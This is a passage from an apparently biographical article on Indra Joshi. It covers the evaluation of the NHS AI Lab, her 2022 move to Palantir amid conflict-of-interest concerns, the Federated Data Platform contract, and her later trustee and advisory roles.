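The most striking result was the estimated £44 million or more saved by one product, which helped staff make urgent treatment decisions. That was about £290 for each of 150,000 patients, and the project had cost £1.25 million. Computer Weekly's *Edinburgh University evaluation of NHS AI Lab finds early promise* adds that hospitals across one region had used the product in emergency care. Neither Computer Weekly nor Arden & GEM names it. Stroke software would fit the description, and Arden & GEM separately mentions projects that helped raise the thrombectomy rate to 10% of stroke patients, but this is not enough to identify the product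 as Brainomix's.

The £44 million is weak evidence about the Lab as a whole. The economists concentrated on mature products whose benefits they could estimate with some confidence, so they were likely to find the successes. Cresswell and Williams later left the quantitative results out of *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* (2026), explaining that a lack of baseline data had limited their scope and robustness. Without measurements from before a product arrives, it is hard to know how much has improved. A manager told the researchers that the Lab's original business case "sort of promised a lot" without leading to any such measurements.

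The evaluators also thought the Lab had made "considerable progress" in supporting new products and learning how to introduce them, according to Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025). But hospitals were unsure how to buy AI, which made even good products hard to spread. Many also lacked the digital systems and reliable data that the software needed. Joshi had made the same point about hardware in 2019.

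Too many projects were in fashionable areas such as diagnosis, and too few helped with needs such as planning resources, even though the 2019 report had made software for running services one of the Lab's six tasks.

In March 2026 Cresswell and Williams compared the Lab with two earlier programmes that they had also evaluated. The National Programme for IT, which began in 2002 and cost £12.7 billion, tried to give every hospital in England electronic records. The Global Digital Exemplar programme spent £302 million from 2017 on hospitals that were already good with technology, and paired them with others that could copy them. Having the same researchers evaluate all three programmes helps the comparison, but their evidence on the Lab is thinner. They interviewed 628 people about the exemplar programme and followed hospitals over several years, which they did not do for the Lab.

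All three programmes suffered from inflated expectations, missing baselines and political deadlines. Both earlier programmes had a central body to direct them, but NHS England and the health department ran the AI Lab jointly, without strong central coordination. The pandemic arrived near the end of the exemplar programme but at the start of the Lab. The exemplar programme also released money to hospitals only as they showed progress, and used its evaluators' findings along the way, while the Lab's evaluation came too late to change much. But many of the Lab's products could show results sooner than electronic records, which depend on a whole hospital changing how it works.

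Cresswell and Williams recommend that future programmes start with basic digital systems, then develop ways for hospitals to learn from each other, and turn to advanced technology last. The Lab had put most of its money into advanced technology.

The evaluators also blamed leadership changes and government reorganisations for slowing the Lab. Joshi's departure in March 2022 was one such change, and NHS England's absorption of NHSX was another. Cresswell and Williams do not name Joshi, and they treat the turnover as a fault of the system that all three programmes shared.

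## The move to Palantir and her roles since 2022

Joshi left on 31 March 2022, while NHS England was absorbing NHSX. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Lovell, she wrote that after "five rewarding years" at NHS England it was "time to take a break". Five years would mean she arrived in 2017, which matches what she had told the Health Foundation.

Within about three weeks, Bloomberg's *Palantir Hires AI Chief From U.K.'s NHS as It Bids to Expand* gave the first report that she was going to Palantir. Digital Health News' *Former NHSX AI director to join US data analytics company Palantir* (2022) followed on 22 April and described her as "set to join", but the date she started is undocumented. London Tech Week still billed her as NHSX's Director of AI for its mid-June conference.

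### The Federated Data Platform

Palantir was then competing for a much bigger NHS contract than the one it had. NHS England had just told suppliers that it planned to buy a Federated Data Platform for an estimated £240 million over three years.

Each hospital trust has long kept its records in its own systems, so a manager who wants to fill an empty operating slot may have to look in several places to find out who is waiting, which staff are free and whether there is a bed. The platform was meant to draw data from those systems and show them together. "Federated" means that each trust or regional body has its own version and controls who can use it. Doctors and nurses would go on using their existing patient records.

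NHS England planned five uses: studying the health of the population, coordinating care between organisations, reducing waiting lists, running vaccination programmes and managing supplies. Palantir's Foundry software was already helping with several of these under the Covid-19 data store contract. Digital Health News reported that Palantir charged £1 for the first months of this work in 2020 and £1 million for a four-month extension, before it won the £23.5 million deal that December.

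By June 2022 the planned contract had grown to £360 million over five years, according to Digital Health News' *Second NHS official to join Palantir as it guns for £360m contract* (2022). More than 80 suppliers had responded to NHS England's first briefing. But the Financial Times found that the briefing papers contained heavy praise for Foundry, and people at the NHS told it that Palantir was the frontrunner. Digital Health News had already called Palantir the frontrunner in April, when it reported Joshi's appointment, so the company had its lead before she could have done anything for it as an employee.

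### The conflict-of-interest objection

Bloomberg said the move might raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Joshi had been one of the most senior people in NHS technology. She had signed contracts with technology companies and overseen the AI Award, and was now joining a company that wanted a large sum from her former employer. Someone in that position knows how the NHS judges suppliers and which officials matter.

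Such moves also raise the more general worry that an official who hopes to work for a supplier has a reason to treat it favourably while still in office. Neither Bloomberg nor the critics quoted at the time accused Joshi of doing this.

Jim Killock, who ran the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, told Lovell that the "revolving door between the NHS and Palantir" was very worrying. Much of his criticism was of Palantir itself and would apply whoever the company hired. He said Palantir was not trustworthy and that the NHS should not rely on it.

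Barry Mulholland, a former NHS divisional manager, was harsher. IT Pro's *Palantir's poaching of former NHSX AI chief branded "scandalous"* took its headline from his Twitter post, in which he also complained of a "clear conflict of interest". He wrote that the two people leading the procurement had been "cheerleading" for Palantir's product across the NHS for six months. He was referring to officials other than Joshi, and did not name them in the words IT Pro quoted. Mulholland was a partner at MBI Healthcare Technologies, so he may have had a commercial interest of his own.

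The early reports by Bloomberg, Lovell and Digital Health News all described the Covid-19 data store, but oddly none mentioned that Joshi had jointly led it, which was her closest connection to Palantir. She had also put her name to the official post defending Palantir's involvement in the data store, which was a good reason to ask what she would be doing at the company. The AI Award was a weaker link, since none of the reports mentioned Palantir receiving any of its money.

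Palantir's answer was vague. It praised her experience in setting standards for data and AI, and said she would work with its "many customers" to improve their operations. The NHS was one of those customers, so this did not rule out NHS work. Palantir also presented the appointment as part of an expansion in which it wanted to add 250 people in Britain that year to the 600 it already employed.

In June 2022 Palantir confirmed that it was hiring Harjeet Dhaliwal, the deputy director of data services at NHS England and NHS Improvement. It told Digital Health News that she would not be "working on any NHS related projects". Palantir had made no such promise about Joshi in its statements to reporters in April.

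### What the lobbying rule covered

Defending NHS England, a spokesperson told Lovell that its contracts forbade staff to "lobby or influence for a new employer" for six months after they left. HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, also asked about the appointment and thought NHS England "seemed unconcerned" because it only cited this rule.

The reports describe that rule in three ways. The spokesperson described a ban on lobbying or influencing for the new employer, but did not specify who must not be lobbied. HSJ described a ban, starting when the person leaves the NHS, on lobbying the government about health care. Joshi's restriction would then have ended around 30 September 2022. Bloomberg described a ban, starting when the person joins the private sector, on lobbying or recruiting old colleagues. In that case, her restriction would have ended somewhat later, depending on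 when she started at Palantir.

Under any of these versions, Joshi could take the job but could not press her former colleagues to choose Palantir during those six months. The reported wording did not bar her from advising Palantir internally on how the NHS works or from helping to write a bid. The spokesperson said that the restrictions "include" the lobbying ban, so her contract may have had other terms, such as a duty of confidentiality.

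A six-month ban was also short for a purchase of this size. In June 2022 NHS England expected to start the procurement in July and choose a supplier in November. According to HSJ's account, the ban would have expired by then. NHS England did not award the contract until November 2023, more than a year after that expiry.

Taking a job is not lobbying, although IT Pro wrote that the appointment "could potentially" break the rule. Neither the coverage of her appointment nor the later accounts of the contract discussed below report that Joshi broke it. A breach could be just a private conversation, which outsiders would find hard to spot, but that is no reason to assume a breach happened.

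### The contract since 2023

A group of companies led by Palantir won the contract in November 2023. NHS England's *Contract explainer* names the others as Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS. It stresses that many assessors scored the bids against set criteria and that no single person made the choice. Work formally began in March 2024. The contract could run for seven years and cost up to £330 million, but NHS England committed only to the first three years, with options to extend.

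No source shows that Joshi worked on the bid. It is not even clear that she was still at Palantir when the company won.

NHS England says that the contract forbids Palantir to sell NHS data or train its own AI models on them. Critics have focused more on whether the NHS could leave Palantir. In a debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley told the Commons in April 2026 that the NHS was renting a service and would have no software of its own at the end. NHS England answers that it owns the products it commissions, including the common data model, which defines what each kind of information means, while Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry. Both accounts can be true, because the NHS would keep its data and definitions if it left but would need another system to run them on.

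Wrigley also revived the complaint about a "revolving door", this time over Ming Tang, who had led the data store with Joshi. Tang was leaving her job as NHS England's chief data and analytics officer and had publicly defended the platform. Wrigley said he would wait to see where she went next, but gave no evidence that she was going to Palantir.

On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith announced that Palantir's contract would end in 2029. Good Law Project, which campaigned against the company's NHS work, says in *WIN* (2026) that it will end in March of that year. The first three years were due to finish in March 2027, so the government is extending the contract by two years but giving up the last two of a possible seven. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, the search for a new supplier will start in the second half of 2027 and take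 about 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

### Her work at Palantir

The Org lists Joshi's title at Palantir as Director of Health, Research & AI. According to her trustee biography, *Dr Indra Joshi*, she worked across the company's "global health and AI portfolio" to improve health and care through better use of data. She described the job to Upliift in almost the same words.

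Much less is known about this work than about her NHS jobs. None of the three accounts names a customer, a project or a result. The word "Global" suggests that her work went beyond Britain, but it may still have included the NHS. The Federated Data Platform is mostly for hospital operations, but her title suggests that she also dealt with medical research.

She had left Palantir by 30 June 2024, when a saved copy of the trustee biography referred to the job in the past tense. She therefore worked there for at most a little over two years, and possibly much less.

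### Trusteeships and other roles

Joshi became a trustee of the women's health charity Wellbeing of Women on 13 July 2023, according to the Charity Commission's register entry, *Trustees WELLBEING OF WOMEN*. If she was still at Palantir then, she held both roles at once. The board has nine members, including Ranee Thakar, president of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The charity's *Board of Trustees and Royal Patron* page still listed Joshi in March 2026.

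Her other trusteeship is outside health. On 7 March 2024 she joined the board of Lift Schools, formerly Academies Enterprise Trust, a charity that runs state schools in England. She sits on its finance committee and its audit and risk committee, according to Lift Schools' *Board of trustees*. The board sets the trust's aims and checks that it complies with charity law, company law and its funding agreement with the government. The Charity Commission's register shows no other trusteeships for Joshi, but academy trusts do not have to register with it.

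According to the trustee biography, she is also an associate editor of BMJ Leader, a journal about leadership in health care. The biography gives no dates for this role, which appears elsewhere only in Lift Schools' copy of the same text. It also lists her as a former member of the World Health Organization's digital health expert group, which is probably the body The Org lists as the "Digital Health Technical Advisory Group". Her membership had ended by the time of the June 2024 copy, but neither source gives a start date.

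There is no sign of a new appointment in 2026. The latest evidence is a copy of Lift Schools' page from 23 November 2026, which still lists her as a trustee. The page does not mention a current employer, but its biography of her has barely changed since 2024 and may be out of date.

### Advising Upliift

By March 2025 Joshi was on the healthcare advisory board of Upliift, a software investor. A colleague connected with Boardwave, a network for software company leaders, had introduced her to Upliift's chief executive. She helped the companies Upliift owned or invested in sell to health systems such as the NHS, which included helping them understand the supplier rules she had written at NHS England. She said that companies often did not know which rules applied to their products, particularly with AI and medical devices, and the 2019 survey had found a similar problem with her own code of conduct.

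She was cautious about AI in the interview. She said there was "a lot of hype" and that AI was "not a magic bullet", because many products still ran into trouble when hospitals tried to use them. Her main example was that if a company promises to save thousands of hours, an NHS manager will ask where the saving is "if I'm still paying my staff".

If software saves each of ten clerks an hour a day, the hospital's wage bill stays the same unless it cuts overtime, employs fewer clerks or gives them other useful work. The time saved may still be worth having, but it does not pay for the software. Joshi had told EMJ four years earlier that AI should give staff more time for patients. In 2025 she warned companies that this benefit alone might not persuade the person who holds the budget.

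She also thought that companies too often digitised "broken processes" without improving them. For example, if a hospital replaces three paper forms that ask for the same information with three online forms, staff still have to enter it three times.

She wanted technology that was "boring but critical" instead, such as software for sterilising equipment or managing deliveries. She said a product that fits into something a hospital already does is easier to sell than one that needs a whole new way of working. Upliift likes to invest in companies that make such products, so she was partly promoting its business. But the Edinburgh evaluators made a similar point the following month about the AI Lab's choice of projects.
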